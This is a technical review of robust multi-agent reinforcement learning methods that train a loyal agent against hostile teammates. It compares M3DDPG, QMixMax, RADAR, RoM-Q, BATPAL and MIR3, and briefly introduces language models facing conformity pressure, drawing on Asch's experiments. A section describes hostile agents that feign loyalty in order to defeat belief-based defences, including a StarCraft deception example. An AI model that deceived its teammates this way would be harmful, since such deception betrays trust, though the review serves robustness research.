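*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2019) presents M3DDPG, which builds on MADDPG. In MADDPG, each agent has an actor network, which chooses its action from what it observes, and a critic network, which estimates its return from the full state and every agent's actions. Agents use the critic only during training, so they can later act on their own observations.

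MADDPG's critic assumes that the other agents will keep to their current policies, while M3DDPG's critic assumes that they will do their worst. In M3DDPG the critic learns to predict

r + γ · min over b of Q(s′, μ(s′), b),

where μ(s′) is the action that the agent's actor would choose in the next state and b is the joint action of all the other agents.

Actions in MADDPG are continuous, such as a push of any strength in any direction, so there are infinitely many joint actions to search. Li and colleagues take a single step instead. They start from the actions that the other agents would currently choose, and shift each one slightly in the direction that lowers the estimated return fastest:

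b̂ⱼ = bⱼ − α · gⱼ / ‖gⱼ‖.

Here gⱼ is the gradient, which gives the change in the estimate for a small change in agent j's action, and α is the step size. They tried step sizes of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. With α = 0 the method is the same as MADDPG, and if α is too large the agents may fail to learn.

One step can fall far short of the worst case. In version 1 of the door game, where shutting a door takes two agents, suppose each antagonist leans on door A with probability 0.2 and on door B otherwise. A leaver that picks A gets out with probability 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. A step of 0.1 raises each antagonist's probability to 0.3 and lowers the leaver's estimate to 0.91, but the worst case is 0, when both antagonists always lean on A. If both antagonists start out always leaning on B, the worst case is still 0, but the estimate stays at 1 because moving either antagonist alone to A leaves door A open,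 which makes the gradient zero.

*SAJA* (2025), which develops attacks on teams of learning agents, uses M3DDPG as one of its defences, with a step size of 0.001. In the door example, a step that small would only lower the estimate from 0.96 to about 0.9596.

Li and colleagues compared M3DDPG with MADDPG in four simulated games, each with two or three cooperating agents and one adversary. In one, three slow predators chase a faster prey, and in another, two agents try to reach a landmark without revealing to the adversary which one it is. In all four games, the cooperating agents scored highest when they had trained with M3DDPG and the adversary with MADDPG, and lowest when the methods were swapped. The researchers then froze the cooperating agents and trained a new adversary from scratch to lower their reward. The M3DDPG agents still received more reward than the MADDPG agents in every game.

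These results show that M3DDPG helps a team with one hostile member, but no cooperating agent was the only loyal one. The adversary was closer to the all-but-one case because it played alone against two or three opponents, and it did best when it had trained with M3DDPG. However, those opponents had goals of their own, and nobody retrained them to defeat it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the single step explores only "locally worst" situations, so an agent may do badly against opponents that behave very differently from its training partners.

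### Answering a predicted attack

In the 2020 factory, each agent chooses among six actions, so finding the exact minimum for seven antagonists would require comparing 279,936 joint actions at every update. Phan and colleagues avoided this search by using QMIX, a method designed for cooperative teams. In QMIX, each agent has a network that scores its own actions, and a mixing network combines these scores into an estimate for the whole team. The mixing weights are never negative, so raising one agent's score can't lower the team's estimate. Choosing each agent's highest-scoring action therefore gives the joint action with the highest estimate, which requires only 42 scores for seven antagonists.

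QMixMax uses QMIX to train the antagonists, which share the goal of lowering the team's reward, while a single protagonist learns to respond to them. Its main steps are as follows:

1. Run an episode with one protagonist and N−1 antagonists, and store what happens.
2. Update a shared value network Q, which estimates the protagonist's return from the state and everyone's actions.
3. Update the antagonists with QMIX, using −r as their reward and −Q as their estimate of future reward.
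4. Combine the antagonists' highest-scoring actions into a predicted joint action, b̂.
5. Move the protagonist's estimate towards r + γ · max over a of Q(s′, a, b̂).

QMixMax considers one predicted joint action and the best single reply to it. Littman's Minimax-Q would instead look for the mixed strategy with the best worst case over all joint actions.

QMIX's non-negative weights also limit what the antagonists can learn. Suppose the leaver in version 1 plays its best strategy, which is to toss a fair coin to choose a door. Two antagonists keep the leaver in half the time if they lean on the same door, and never if they lean on different doors, so the better door for one depends on the other's choice. But in any situation QMIX gives each antagonist a fixed ranking of its own actions, whatever its teammates do, so it can't represent these payoffs correctly.

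### Three answers to the door game

Apart from their approximations, M3DDPG and QMixMax differ from Minimax-Q in which side has to commit to an action first. The table shows the value each rule would assign to version 1 with two antagonists. In the repeated game, the leaver can keep trying and the discount factor is 0.95.

| Rule | Which side commits first | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
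| Exact form of M3DDPG's rule | The leaver picks a door | 0 | 0 |
| Minimax-Q | Neither side sees the other's choice | 1/2 | about 0.95 |
| Exact form of QMixMax's rule | The antagonists pick a door | 1 | 1 |

Under M3DDPG's exact rule, both doors appear worthless, because the antagonists can always hold whichever one the leaver has picked. The leaver then has no reason to prefer one door to the other, or to toss a coin. Under QMixMax's rule, if the antagonists are predicted to hold A, the leaver instead picks B and expects to get out for certain. Once the antagonists learn to hold B, the leaver switches to A, and so on. Whenever training stops, the leaver is left with one fixed door and a guarantee of 0. QMixMax's estimate for the repeated game is nearly right, but the policy it leads to may never get the leaver out.

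The true value always lies between the two estimates. In version 2, one agent can shut a door, so the two antagonists can hold both doors shut, and all three rules give the correct value of 0. M3DDPG's and QMixMax's exact rules give wrong values only in games where a side gains by keeping its choice unpredictable.

Whether an agent needs to be unpredictable depends on what the hostile agents can see. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, study a team whose controller plans an action for every member, but whose hostile members can secretly replace their own actions. They prove that if the hostile members see the plan before they act, the controller can achieve the best possible guarantee without randomising. If they can't see it, randomising may be necessary. M3DDPG's exact rule is therefore correct when the antagonists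 can see which door the leaver is heading for, but too pessimistic when they can't.

### The factory tests of 2020

Phan and colleagues tested QMixMax as part of a broader method, the antagonist-ratio training scheme (ARTS). ARTS keeps a protagonist policy and an antagonist policy for each position in the team, so a team of eight needs 16 policies. Before each episode, it randomly selects which positions will be hostile, at a ratio the designer fixes in advance. Protagonists and antagonists then learn from the same episode. Because the hostile positions keep changing, the protagonists can't learn to rely on particular teammates.

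In the simulated factory, agents move along conveyor belts to a series of machines and then to an exit. Agents can share a position only at certain hubs, so an antagonist can block a protagonist's path. The researchers trained teams of four and eight agents for 5,000 episodes and repeated each training run 50 times. They combined ARTS with QMIX and, separately, with independent Q-learning, in which each agent treats all the others as part of its surroundings. They also built Minimax, a variant of QMixMax in which the antagonists learn independently instead of through QMIX.

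The test paired trained protagonists with antagonists from other training runs and measured the share of protagonists that finished their tasks and reached the exit. The results for teams of four were as follows.

| How the protagonists trained | Hostile agents in training | Completion during training | Tests with three hostile teammates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 0 of 4 | Rose slowly | At most 0.5 |
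| QMIX | 0 of 4 | Close to 1 | At most 0.5 |
| Independent Q-learning with ARTS | 3 of 4 | Close to 1 | Highly resilient |
| QMIX with ARTS | 3 of 4 | Close to 1 | Highly resilient |
| Minimax | 3 of 4 | Fell after about 3,000 episodes | Poor |
| QMixMax | 3 of 4 | Fell after about 3,000 episodes | Poor |

Phan and colleagues describe only Minimax and QMixMax as training for a single protagonist. But in a team of four, an antagonist ratio of 0.75 also means three hostile agents and one loyal one, so all four methods in the lower part of the table trained agents for the all-but-one case. They did so in the same factory and for the same number of episodes. Under every method, each protagonist was the only loyal agent in about 1,250 episodes on average. Two of these methods produced capable lone agents, so the factory was not too hard for a single protagonist, at least against the antagonists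 it met. QMixMax more likely failed because of the way it learns.

The paper doesn't explain the decline. The overestimate is a more likely cause than the fixed choices in the door example. QMixMax's update values each situation as if the protagonist could choose its reply after learning what every antagonist was about to do, but in the factory all the agents move at once. The fixed choices can't be the whole reason, because the successful Q-learning protagonists also nearly always take their highest-scoring action.

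Minimax and QMixMax improved slightly faster than the other methods in the first 1,000 episodes, but the antagonists were probably easy to beat then because all the agents began by choosing many of their actions at random. The share of random actions fell by 0.002 percentage points per step to a minimum of 1%. If it started at 100%, it reached that minimum after 49,500 steps, or about 990 full-length episodes.

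In teams of eight, QMixMax and Minimax followed a similar pattern. This result is weaker evidence about the cause, because a ratio of 0.75 means six hostile agents and two loyal ones, while QMixMax and Minimax both train with seven hostile agents.

QMixMax was more successful at producing antagonists. Phan and colleagues measured the antagonists' strength by flaw probability, the average share of protagonists that the antagonists kept from finishing. With four agents, QMixMax's antagonists had the highest flaw probability, at 0.67. With eight agents, antagonists trained by independent Q-learning at a ratio of 0.75 had the highest, at 0.71. The researchers therefore recommend QMixMax for finding flaws in settings that seem easy.

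A high flaw probability may only mean that the antagonists make success impossible, as the saboteurs did in Lauffer and colleagues' coin game. But in the four-agent factory, protagonists trained with ARTS did well against three hostile agents, so the failures of other protagonists point to weaknesses in their policies. The figure of 0.67 is an average over several kinds of protagonist, including the poor ones trained with QMixMax and Minimax, so it overstates the risk to a well-trained agent.

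### Drawing the ratio at random

ARTS needs a ratio chosen in advance, and designers rarely know how many agents will fail. Phan and colleagues replaced the fixed ratio with a random one in their 2021 method, RADAR. Training consists of 4,000 phases, and each phase has three steps:

- draw an antagonist ratio at random between 0 and 1;
- run ten episodes at that ratio, choosing the hostile agents at random each time;
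- update the protagonists in odd-numbered phases and the antagonists in even-numbered ones, leaving the other side unchanged.

A team of four has a single protagonist in about a quarter of the phases, and a team of sixteen does in about a sixteenth of them.

RADAR estimates a side's value as the sum of its members' values, which works for any number of members. It can't use QMIX's mixing network because that network has a fixed number of inputs, and the number of protagonists keeps changing. RADAR also scales the return by the share of agents that are protagonists, so that episodes with many protagonists don't dominate learning.

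The protagonists and antagonists need separate sums because their values are opposite, so a single sum over both sides could always be zero. *HARL-A* (2025), a framework for training opposing teams of simulated robots, describes the same problem when two teams share a critic. The critic's estimate shrinks towards zero whichever team is winning, so neither team gets a useful learning signal.

Phan and colleagues tested RADAR in a factory with four or sixteen agents and in a predator-prey game with four or eight predators. They ran each method 20 times, for 40,000 episodes per run, eight times as long as in 2020. Throughout training, they tested the protagonists with agents they had trained beforehand, so every method faced the same test agents. In some tests half the team were unfamiliar loyal agents, and in others a quarter, half or three quarters of the team was hostile. A method's worst-case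 score was its lowest in any of these tests.

RADAR had the best worst-case score in three of the four settings. In the four-predator game, three methods that train without antagonists did about as well. With unfamiliar loyal teammates, those methods did slightly better than RADAR except in the sixteen-agent factory. M3DDPG did worst in every setting on both measures. RADAR's worst-case score in the small factory includes tests with a single loyal agent, because three quarters of a team of four is all but one.

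Phan and colleagues also trained a version of RADAR with the ratio fixed at (N−1)/N, so every episode had a single protagonist. In the factory, its protagonists improved faster than those of any other version, then peaked and gradually got worse. The researchers say the antagonists eventually learned to stall the lone protagonist.

This decline appeared in tests where either none or half of the team was hostile. The test agents did not change during training, so the scores fell because the protagonists got worse at something they had previously been able to do, even with loyal teammates, and not because the test became harder.

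M3DDPG's poor results may have other causes. Its inventors designed it for continuous actions, and Phan and colleagues had to adapt it for agents that choose among a few moves. They didn't test MADDPG, the method M3DDPG builds on, so we can't tell how much of the trouble came from the worst-case assumption and how much from MADDPG itself. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), which presents a benchmark for agents with partly shared interests, gives some reason to suspect MADDPG. In one task, M3DDPG, MADDPG and a related method broke down numerically in every run in which each agent's reward included the others' payoffs, while three methods of other kinds learned normally. M3DDPG also broke down occasionally in five other tasks, for reasons the paper doesn't identify.

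### An unsolvable task or a lost signal

Phan and colleagues attribute these failures to tasks that one agent can't solve and to M3DDPG's worst-case assumption, which leaves it with very little training signal from the start. A better method might restore the training signal, but no method can help if the task is unsolvable.

The predator-prey game is the clearest example of a task that one agent may be unable to solve, since a capture requires a second predator in sight. Each predator sees only a 5-by-5 area, which is about half of the 7-by-7 grid used for four predators and a quarter of the 10-by-10 grid used for eight. Each antagonist therefore has more room to stay out of view on the larger grid, although more antagonists have to hide there.

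The factory is harder to judge. The 2020 results suggest that a lone agent can succeed there, but in the 2021 version antagonists can block the path from the entrance and keep the other agents from starting their tasks. Among other differences, every agent could see all the others' positions in 2020 but only its immediate surroundings in 2021. The 2020 antagonists also had only 5,000 episodes to discover a blockade, so that version's near-perfect completion rate may overstate what a lone agent can guarantee.

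An impossible task can also destroy the training signal. In a single round of version 2, for example, the leaver might estimate each door's value at 1 after training with loyal teammates. If two antagonists then hold both doors shut and the learning rate is 0.5, each failure halves the estimate for the door it tried, so after ten failures at each door both estimates are about 0.001. If trying a door also carries a small penalty, the leaver soon prefers to stay where it is, even after the loyal teammates return. This could explain why the lone protagonists of 2021 got worse in tests with friendly teammates. If so, both explanations would be correct, because an unwinnable situation in training would have erased skills that were useful elsewhere.

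More recent experiments help separate the two explanations. Lauffer and colleagues used a two-player coin game, where a single hostile partner means that all but one agent is hostile. The agent that trained with a saboteur later failed even with rational partners, although other agents did well with them. The task was therefore solvable with rational partners, but the agent had learned nothing from training with the saboteur.

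Changing the adversary's goal restored some of the learning signal. Lauffer and colleagues rewarded the adversary for increasing the agent's regret instead of for making the agent fail, and did not require the adversary to act rationally. The agent scored only 0.13 at the end of training, but it scored 0.42 and 0.50 in the two tests with rational partners.

Savcı (2026), in *Learning to Contest*, instead kept the training method and changed the game. Six agents share a resource that provides one unit at each step. An agent that claims the unit alone gets all of it, but if several claim it, a fraction c is wasted and they split the rest. Some agents are free-riders that try to get as much as possible for themselves. The others train against a growing collection of free-riders whose behavior is also learned, and learn when to let a free-rider have the unit and when to contest it.

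Savcı divides a free-rider's share of the resource by its fair share, so 1 is fair and 6 means one free-rider took everything. After training, free-riders that had learned to exploit the team scored between 1.2 and 1.5. A free-rider that simply claimed every unit scored 1.28 when contesting wasted 30% of the unit and 3.93 when it wasted 90%. At 90% waste, an agent that contested a lone free-rider got only 0.05 units. In another version, the richest claimant always won, so a poorer agent gained nothing by contesting, and a learned free-rider scored about 5.5.

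The method therefore worked only to the extent that agents could gain by acting against the free-riders. This supports the view that no kind of training works on some tasks, but it's indirect evidence about teams in which all but one agent is hostile, because free-riders want the resource for themselves and don't try to harm the team, and at most four of the six agents were free-riders during training.

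Training can also fail because the adversary learns faster than the agent. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) describes training a wind farm controller in alternation with an adversary that falsifies its sensor readings. The adversaries consistently beat the controllers they had trained with, and few controllers earned a positive reward against a broad range of adversaries. The adversaries also forgot earlier attacks, and later ones did less damage to a standard controller than the first. An agent trained this way may therefore face opponents too strong for it to learn from, yet still not meet every attack it needs to withstand. This experiment had one controller and no teammates, but the same could happen to a lone cooperating agent.

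QMixMax's failure in the four-agent factory looks like a fault in the method, because other training for the same case succeeded. In predator-prey, the task is probably the main obstacle. In the 2021 factory, either the method or the task could be the cause. One way to find out would be to freeze the antagonists at the end of training and train a new protagonist against them from scratch. If the new protagonist did well, the old one's training must have gone wrong. If it failed too, the antagonists may have made the task impossible.

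### Antagonists that never do their worst

Even successful training may not reveal how much an agent can guarantee. Sun and Wang prove this for a team of two with one hostile member, where the loyal agent even knows which member is hostile.

Two buildings illustrate their result. In each, a leaver with one hostile teammate picks door A or door B. The teammate can hold door A shut in the first building and door B shut in the second, but the leaver doesn't know which building it is in. During training the teammate never touches a door, so the leaver always gets out and its experience is the same in both buildings.

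The leaver could guarantee its escape by always choosing B in the first building and always choosing A in the second. But it can't tell the buildings apart, so it must choose A with the same probability, p, in both. Its guaranteed chance of escape is then 1 − p in the first building and p in the second, so in at least one of them it falls short of 1 by 1/2 or more. Over K episodes, the total shortfall is at least K/2 in one of the buildings, for any K and any learning method.

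An agent can learn if the hostile agents always respond in the most damaging way. Sun and Wang give a method whose total shortfall in that case grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average shortfall per episode approaches zero. If the hostile agents respond less harmfully, the bound on the shortfall increases by the difference between the reward the agent earned and the reward it would have earned against their most damaging response. The method also depends on a planning step that nobody has shown how to carry out quickly.

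The same limit applies to any lone agent trained against learned antagonists. The protagonists in the four-agent factory of 2020 may have done so well because they could cope with any three hostile teammates, or because the antagonists they trained with had not yet found the best place to stand.

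## What robustness to an unknown number of hostile agents costs

Training an agent as the only loyal one prepares it for a single situation, but an agent in use rarely knows how many of its teammates are hostile. Designers can instead prepare it for fewer antagonists, or for an unknown number. In published tests, agents prepared with the best of these methods perform as well or nearly as well as others when everyone cooperates. But the tests include few antagonists, at most three in a team of ten, and they cover the all-but-one case only in teams of two, where it takes just one antagonist.

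### Too many sets to list

A team of N agents has 2ᴺ − 1 possible non-empty sets of hostile members. Eight agents have 255 such sets, of which eight leave one protagonist and one leaves none. Sixteen agents have 65,535, of which sixteen leave one protagonist. If training drew every set equally often, a given member of the larger team would be the only protagonist in one of every 65,535 episodes on average. In the 40,000 episodes of a training run by Phan and colleagues in 2021, that would happen less than once on average.

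Their method, RADAR, samples the proportion of hostile agents first, so the all-but-one case comes up much more often. But there are 12,870 ways to choose eight hostile agents out of sixteen, and no training run of that length can include each of them often. Other methods therefore fix the number of hostile agents, infer which agents are hostile, or discourage policies that depend heavily on teammates.

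### The worst choice of victims

Nisioti, Bloembergen and Kaisers (2021), in *Robust Multi-agent Q-learning in Cooperative Games with Adversaries*, fix the number of hostile agents, K, but not their identities. Their algorithm, RoM-Q, extends Minimax-Q. At each learning step it

- lists every set of K agents;
- solves a linear program for each set, which gives the other agents' best mixed strategy against it;
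- takes the lowest of the resulting values as its estimate of future reward.

The attacks are hypothetical, so training doesn't need actual antagonists. The number of programs is the number of ways to choose K hostile agents out of N. With eight agents, that is 70 programs if four are hostile and eight if seven are. All the programs use the same payoff table, so preparing for seven antagonists takes fewer calculations than preparing for four.

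Solving a separate program for each set can make the estimate too high, because each program assumes that the loyal agents know who is hostile. Suppose one of the leaver's teammates can shut only door A, the other can shut only door B, and exactly one of them is hostile. A leaver that knows which teammate is hostile can always get out through the door that teammate can't shut, so both programs give a value of 1. A leaver that doesn't know can guarantee only 1/2. This error doesn't arise in the all-but-one case, because a lone agent that knows K also knows that everyone else is hostile.

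Nisioti and colleagues tested RoM-Q on two connected computers, each able to hold three tasks. A new task reaches each computer with probability 0.5 per step. A computer earns 8 points for every step in which it doesn't overflow and loses 100 when it does. Executing a task subtracts 4 points on the first computer and 1 on the second, and passing a task to the other computer subtracts 2. Without attacks, the best policy earns 14 points per step on average, which is 16 for avoiding overflows minus 2 for having the second computer execute every task.

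An adversary takes over one computer, leaving the other as the only protagonist, and can switch between them at every step. Ordinary Q-learning scored highest without attacks, but its score fell sharply once attacks came in more than a tenth of the steps. It had learned to let tasks pile up because handling them loses points, so one bad action could cause an overflow. RoM-Q cleared tasks early. Without attacks it scored slightly lower than Q-learning, but it outscored both Q-learning and Minimax-Q against every attacker in the test.

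Caution carried little penalty here because clearing a task early loses a few points, while an overflow loses 100. The attackers also chose whatever looked most damaging at the current step, without planning ahead.

### Acting on beliefs about teammates

The 2023 paper in which Li and colleagues criticise treating all other agents as adversaries also proposes an alternative. They model the team as a Bayesian game, in which each player has a hidden type. At the start of an episode, chance makes each agent loyal or hostile. A loyal agent begins with a prior belief about the others' types, updates it as it observes them, and looks for the policy that attains

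max over π of E[ min over π̂ of V(θ, π, π̂) ].

Here θ is the list of types, E is the average over the agent's current belief about θ, π is the loyal agents' policy, π̂ is the hostile agents' policy, and V is the expected return. An agent that is nearly sure its teammates are loyal can therefore cooperate fully, then become more cautious as evidence against them builds up. Updating the belief exactly by Bayes' rule would require knowing the other agents' policies, so a neural network estimates the belief from what the agent has seen and done.

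In training, half of the episodes had no antagonist and half had exactly one. Used as a prior, this split gives zero probability to two or more antagonists, and Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero. In a team of four, an agent that updated exactly from this prior could therefore never conclude that all three of its teammates were hostile.

One of the tests does have a lone protagonist. Two agents play 100 rounds and have to choose the same action in one state and different actions in the other. With a hostile partner, the best policy is to toss a coin, and the highest expected score is 50. Tossing a coin is also the best policy for the leaver in version 1 of the door game with two antagonists. The other two tests, a foraging task and a StarCraft battle, each have one hostile agent out of four, and the highest possible scores under attack are 1.0 and 20. The method came close to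 the highest possible score under attack in all three tests. Without an attack, it did about as well as MAPPO, the cooperative training method it builds on.

In the larger tests, an antagonist could withhold its help and mislead its teammates, but it had few other ways to stop them. In the foraging task, Li and colleagues turned off collisions so that an antagonist couldn't block the others. In StarCraft, the antagonist couldn't attack its own side, and the team had four soldiers against three enemies, so the three loyal soldiers still faced equal numbers.

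### Mild and severe attackers

An agent that expects every hostile teammate to do its worst may respond badly to one with some other aim. Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, therefore sort attackers by the damage they do to a reference team that trained without attacks:

severity = (V_max − V_attack) / (V_max − V_min).

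V_max is the reference team's return without an attack, V_attack is its return under this attack, and V_min is its return under the worst attack on the same agent. The BATPAL method usually divides the severity scale from 0 to 1 into four levels. At each level, it trains the attacker that most harms the learning team while its severity against the reference team stays within that level. The loyal agents learn to estimate which agent is hostile, if any, and how severe the attack is.

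If the agents knew the hostile agent and its level, k out of K, the best policy for that level would have a regret of at most

(k/K) · (V_max − V_min).

This bound follows directly because the reference policy already loses no more than this to any attacker in the level. On one StarCraft map, V_max is 15.3 and V_min is 4, so with four levels the bound is about 2.8 for the mildest attackers and 11.3 for the most severe. The bound at the top level equals the whole range between V_min and V_max, so it guarantees nothing beyond what the reference team already had.

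Kazari and Dán compared BATPAL with the 2023 Bayesian method and with ordinary MAPPO. In each cell below, the first score is without an attack and the second is with one hostile agent trained to minimise the team's reward. The StarCraft scores are win rates. The others are rescaled rewards, so 0 doesn't mean the team got no reward.

| Task | Agents | Ordinary training | 2023 Bayesian method | BATPAL |
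|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 5 | 0.97 / 0.24 | 0.59 / 0.15 | 1.00 / 0.35 |
| Covering landmarks | 3 | 0.99 / 0.53 | 0.97 / 0.49 | 1.00 / 0.81 |
| StarCraft, small map | 5 | 0.96 / 0.00 | 0.96 / 0.35 | 0.98 / 0.72 |
| StarCraft, large map | 10 | 1.00 / 0.46 | 0.98 / 0.75 | 1.00 / 0.89 |

BATPAL loses no performance when there is no attack and does better than both alternatives under one, but its training takes 2.4 to 4.2 times as long as ordinary training. The 2023 method does worse here than in its own paper. In foraging it loses more than a third of the rescaled score even when every agent is loyal, and under attack it does worse than ordinary training in two of the four tasks.

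Much of BATPAL's success comes from its beliefs. Without them, its win rate under attack on the small map fell from 0.72 to 0.33. Even an agent that was given the true level and the hostile agent's identity, instead of estimating them, had a win rate of only 0.34. Kazari and Dán explain that the level describes how severe an attack is but not what the attacker does, so an agent that relies on it can still respond wrongly to an unfamiliar attack.

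They also trained a version for three antagonists on the large map, treating the three as a single agent. Training has to explore all 120 ways to choose three agents out of ten. Against reward-minimising attackers, this version won 32% of its games with two hostile agents and none with three. The two rival methods in that test also won none with three.

Seven loyal agents were therefore not enough to win on this map with any policy trained so far. The guarantee never rises as more members turn hostile, so if seven loyal agents can't win there under any policy, one can't either. A better policy for the seven may exist, but these results make the all-but-one case look hopeless in this game.

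### Depending less on teammates

A team can also train without any antagonists, real or hypothetical. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) presents MIR3, which changes only the reward, from r to

r − λ · I(h; a).

I(h; a) is the mutual information between the agents' histories and their actions, which measures how much the actions depend on the histories. The number λ sets the size of the penalty. If a teammate shouts "A" or "B" with equal probability, a leaver that always follows the shout has a mutual information of one bit, while one that tosses a coin instead has zero. The penalty pushes agents to respond to their teammates only when doing so earns enough extra reward to outweigh it, so a hostile teammate has less influence over them.

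However, a leaver that always takes door A also has no mutual information, and two antagonists in version 1 can hold that door shut every time. The penalty makes agents harder to mislead but not necessarily harder to predict. The method's theoretical guarantee doesn't rule out this failure. It bounds the sum of the team's performance with and without an attack, so a team could meet the bound and still fail under every attack. The proof also assumes that all histories are equally likely when averaged over the possible hostile sets, which the paper concedes may not hold.

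The tests used six StarCraft maps and a task in which ten robots must gather in one place. The researchers found the StarCraft maps unsolvable with one hostile soldier, so they gave the team extra soldiers. They later tested two antagonists, for example in a team of five facing three enemies. MIR3 withstood attacks better than its rivals in both settings, and the paper reports no loss of performance without an attack. With real robots, its average reward under attack was 14.29% higher than the best rival's. Training took 3% to 17% longer than without the penalty. But when λ was too large, agents ignored information they needed, and performance collapsed with and without an attack.

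The extra soldiers matter for the wider question of whether the task stays solvable. If one antagonist already makes the original battle unwinnable, the result depends on how many loyal soldiers remain, and a lone soldier against three enemies has little chance of winning, however well it trains.

Mguni and colleagues limit the number of faults rather than the number of hostile agents. They penalize their Switcher for each malfunction it causes, and also consider setting a fixed limit on malfunctions. They prove that their game has a unique minimax value even though the penalty makes it no longer zero-sum, and report a gain of 21.4% in a game of tag. The Switcher disables only one agent at a time, so it can cause at most 50 hostile actions in a 50-step episode, while seven antagonists in a team of eight take 350.

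### Comparing the price of caution

The table compares the four methods using test results from each method's own paper. BATPAL's scores are win rates on the large StarCraft map, and the scores for two and three antagonists come from the separately trained version.

| Method | Most antagonists tested | Score without an attack | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoM-Q | 1 of 2 | Slightly below ordinary Q-learning, where the best possible is 14 per step | Higher than Q-learning and Minimax-Q |
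| 2023 Bayesian method | 1 of 2, and 1 of 4 | About the same as ordinary training | Close to the limits of 50, 1.0 and 20 |
| MIR3 | 2 of 5 | No loss reported | Higher than its rivals |
| BATPAL | 3 of 10 | 1.00 | 0.89 with one, 0.32 with two, 0 with three |

Preparing for a few antagonists therefore sacrifices little and helps when there are only a few. It is less clear whether it beats preparing for N−1. M3DDPG, which treats every other agent as hostile, did worse than the newer methods in the tests of the 2023 Bayesian method and of MIR3, but the conditions favoured the newer methods. Those tests had only one or two antagonists, and the researchers had to keep M3DDPG's step towards the worst case small so that the agents could still learn. Nobody has compared the methods in a large team with one loyal member.

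Differences in tuning make the comparison even less certain. In a 2025 study, Li and colleagues ran 82,620 experiments on robot hands, drones, traffic lights and power grids. They varied 15 settings, such as the learning rate and the size of the neural network, and tested the resulting policies under 13 kinds of disturbance. In 9 of 18 tasks, these settings affected the results more than the choice of learning algorithm did. Better settings raised the performance of existing robust methods by an average of 89% without disturbances and 66% with them. The gap between 0.35 and 0.72 on the small StarCraft map could therefore come partly from tuning.

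The same study found that policies that cooperate better also withstand mild disturbances better, but that this link weakens as the disturbances grow. A policy that copes with small errors in every agent's actions may still fail when a single agent receives false observations. The study never made an agent fully hostile. In its action tests, the disturbance had a weight of 0.1 in every agent's behaviour or 0.2 in one agent's. Since the link weakens even within this range, good results under mild faults are poor evidence of how a policy would perform against N−1 antagonists.

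### Antagonists that behave well at first

Methods that infer who is hostile have a weakness that a fixed maximin policy lacks, because antagonists can influence the inference. Suppose an agent begins with a 50% belief that its teammates are hostile, and its training has taught it that hostile teammates sabotage half of all rounds. If they help five times in a row, Bayes' rule lowers the belief to

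0.5⁵ / (0.5⁵ + 1) = 1/33,

or about 3%. In the sixth round, acting alone earns 2 points, while acting jointly earns 10 if the others help and loses 100 if they don't. At these payoffs, joint action is worthwhile below the 7% threshold found earlier, so the agent acts jointly.

But suppose that hostile teammates always help for five rounds and then strike. Five helpful rounds are then no evidence of loyalty, so the probability of hostility is still 50% and joint action is worth −45 points on average. The agent applied Bayes' rule correctly but with the wrong model of how hostile teammates behave. If its model had included this strategy, it would have kept its belief at 50% and acted alone.

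The 2023 Bayesian method's guarantee doesn't rule out such an attack. Li and colleagues prove that acting on updated beliefs does at least as well as acting on the prior, but only as time goes to infinity, when the belief has converged to the truth. An antagonist can do its damage before then. One that behaves loyally forever may keep the belief from settling, but it does no harm.

The experiments are more reassuring than the proof. Each attacker trained against the agents' frozen policies and belief network, so it could have learned to pretend to be loyal if that helped, and the method still came close to the highest possible scores. Deception did work on a version without beliefs. In StarCraft, a hostile agent walked forward as if to help, two damaged soldiers retreated behind it, and the enemy killed a weaker soldier they had left exposed.

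Kazari and Dán tested a related threat, attackers trained to do damage while behaving almost normally. On the small StarCraft map, BATPAL won 72% of its games against the plain reward-minimising attacker but 52% against one of these subtler attackers. Agents that had trained against each attacker and knew which one they faced won 75% and 83% respectively. The subtler attacker was thus easier to beat than the plain one only for a team that knew about it and didn't have to work it out. The gap between BATPAL and the informed agents was larger for this attacker in all four tasks. A third attacker, which stayed even closer to normal behaviour, did less damage. None of the three was designed to wait before attacking.

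Two guarantees survive deception. The first holds only on average. Let W be the value of the Bayesian formula when E is the average over the prior. The minimum in the formula covers every policy of the hostile agents, including those that begin with good behaviour, so a policy that attains W earns at least W on average if the prior is right. It may still do badly against a particular hostile set. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and a set has prior probability p, the policy's expected return against that set is at least

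(W − (1 − p)) / p.

With W = 0.9, this is 0.8 for a set with probability 0.5, but 0 for a set with probability 0.1. A designer who assigns the all-but-one case a low prior because it seems unlikely gets almost no protection in that case.

The second guarantee comes from limiting how much the agent risks on its belief. Suppose the agent in the example acts jointly only if the worst result would leave its total no more than 2 points below what it would have earned alone. It can then try joint action in the first round, where it might earn 0 instead of 2. If the others refuse to help, it acts alone from then on. If they help for five rounds, it is 40 points ahead, but a loss of 100 in the sixth would put it 62 points behind, so it acts alone in that round. The agent never ends up more than 2 points behind what it would have earned alone, however many antagonists there are and however long they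 pretend to be loyal. If its teammates are loyal, it earns 8 points less in the sixth round than it would have by acting jointly.

This rule requires the agent to know the worst possible loss and to be able to return to acting alone. If hostile teammates can use the early rounds to weaken its position, the agent has to compare its total with the security value of its current state, which brings back the problem of computing that value. In a task like version 2 of the door game, the security value is 0, so there is no guaranteed payoff for the rule to protect.

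## How one sound language model fares among hostile or wrong ones

An agent loses nothing by ignoring hostile teammates that can only talk, if it is able to ignore them. In experiments from the 1950s, many people couldn't. Ignoring teammates may also be hard for language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text, because the teammates' messages arrive in the same text as the task.

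### One student against the room

Asch's *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955) describes groups of seven to nine students who compared the lengths of lines. In each of 18 rounds, they saw one card with a single line and another with three, and each student said aloud which of the three matched the single line. All but one were Asch's confederates, who gave the same wrong answer in 12 of the rounds. The remaining student did not know about the arrangement and answered near the end.

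People who match these lines alone make mistakes less than 1% of the time, but the 123 students who faced a unanimous group chose the wrong line 36.8% of the time. About a quarter of them never gave in, while almost 11% went along with the group in at least ten of the 12 rounds, according to the British Psychological Society's magazine, The Psychologist. The confederates could only talk, so a student who ignored them would have scored about 99%.

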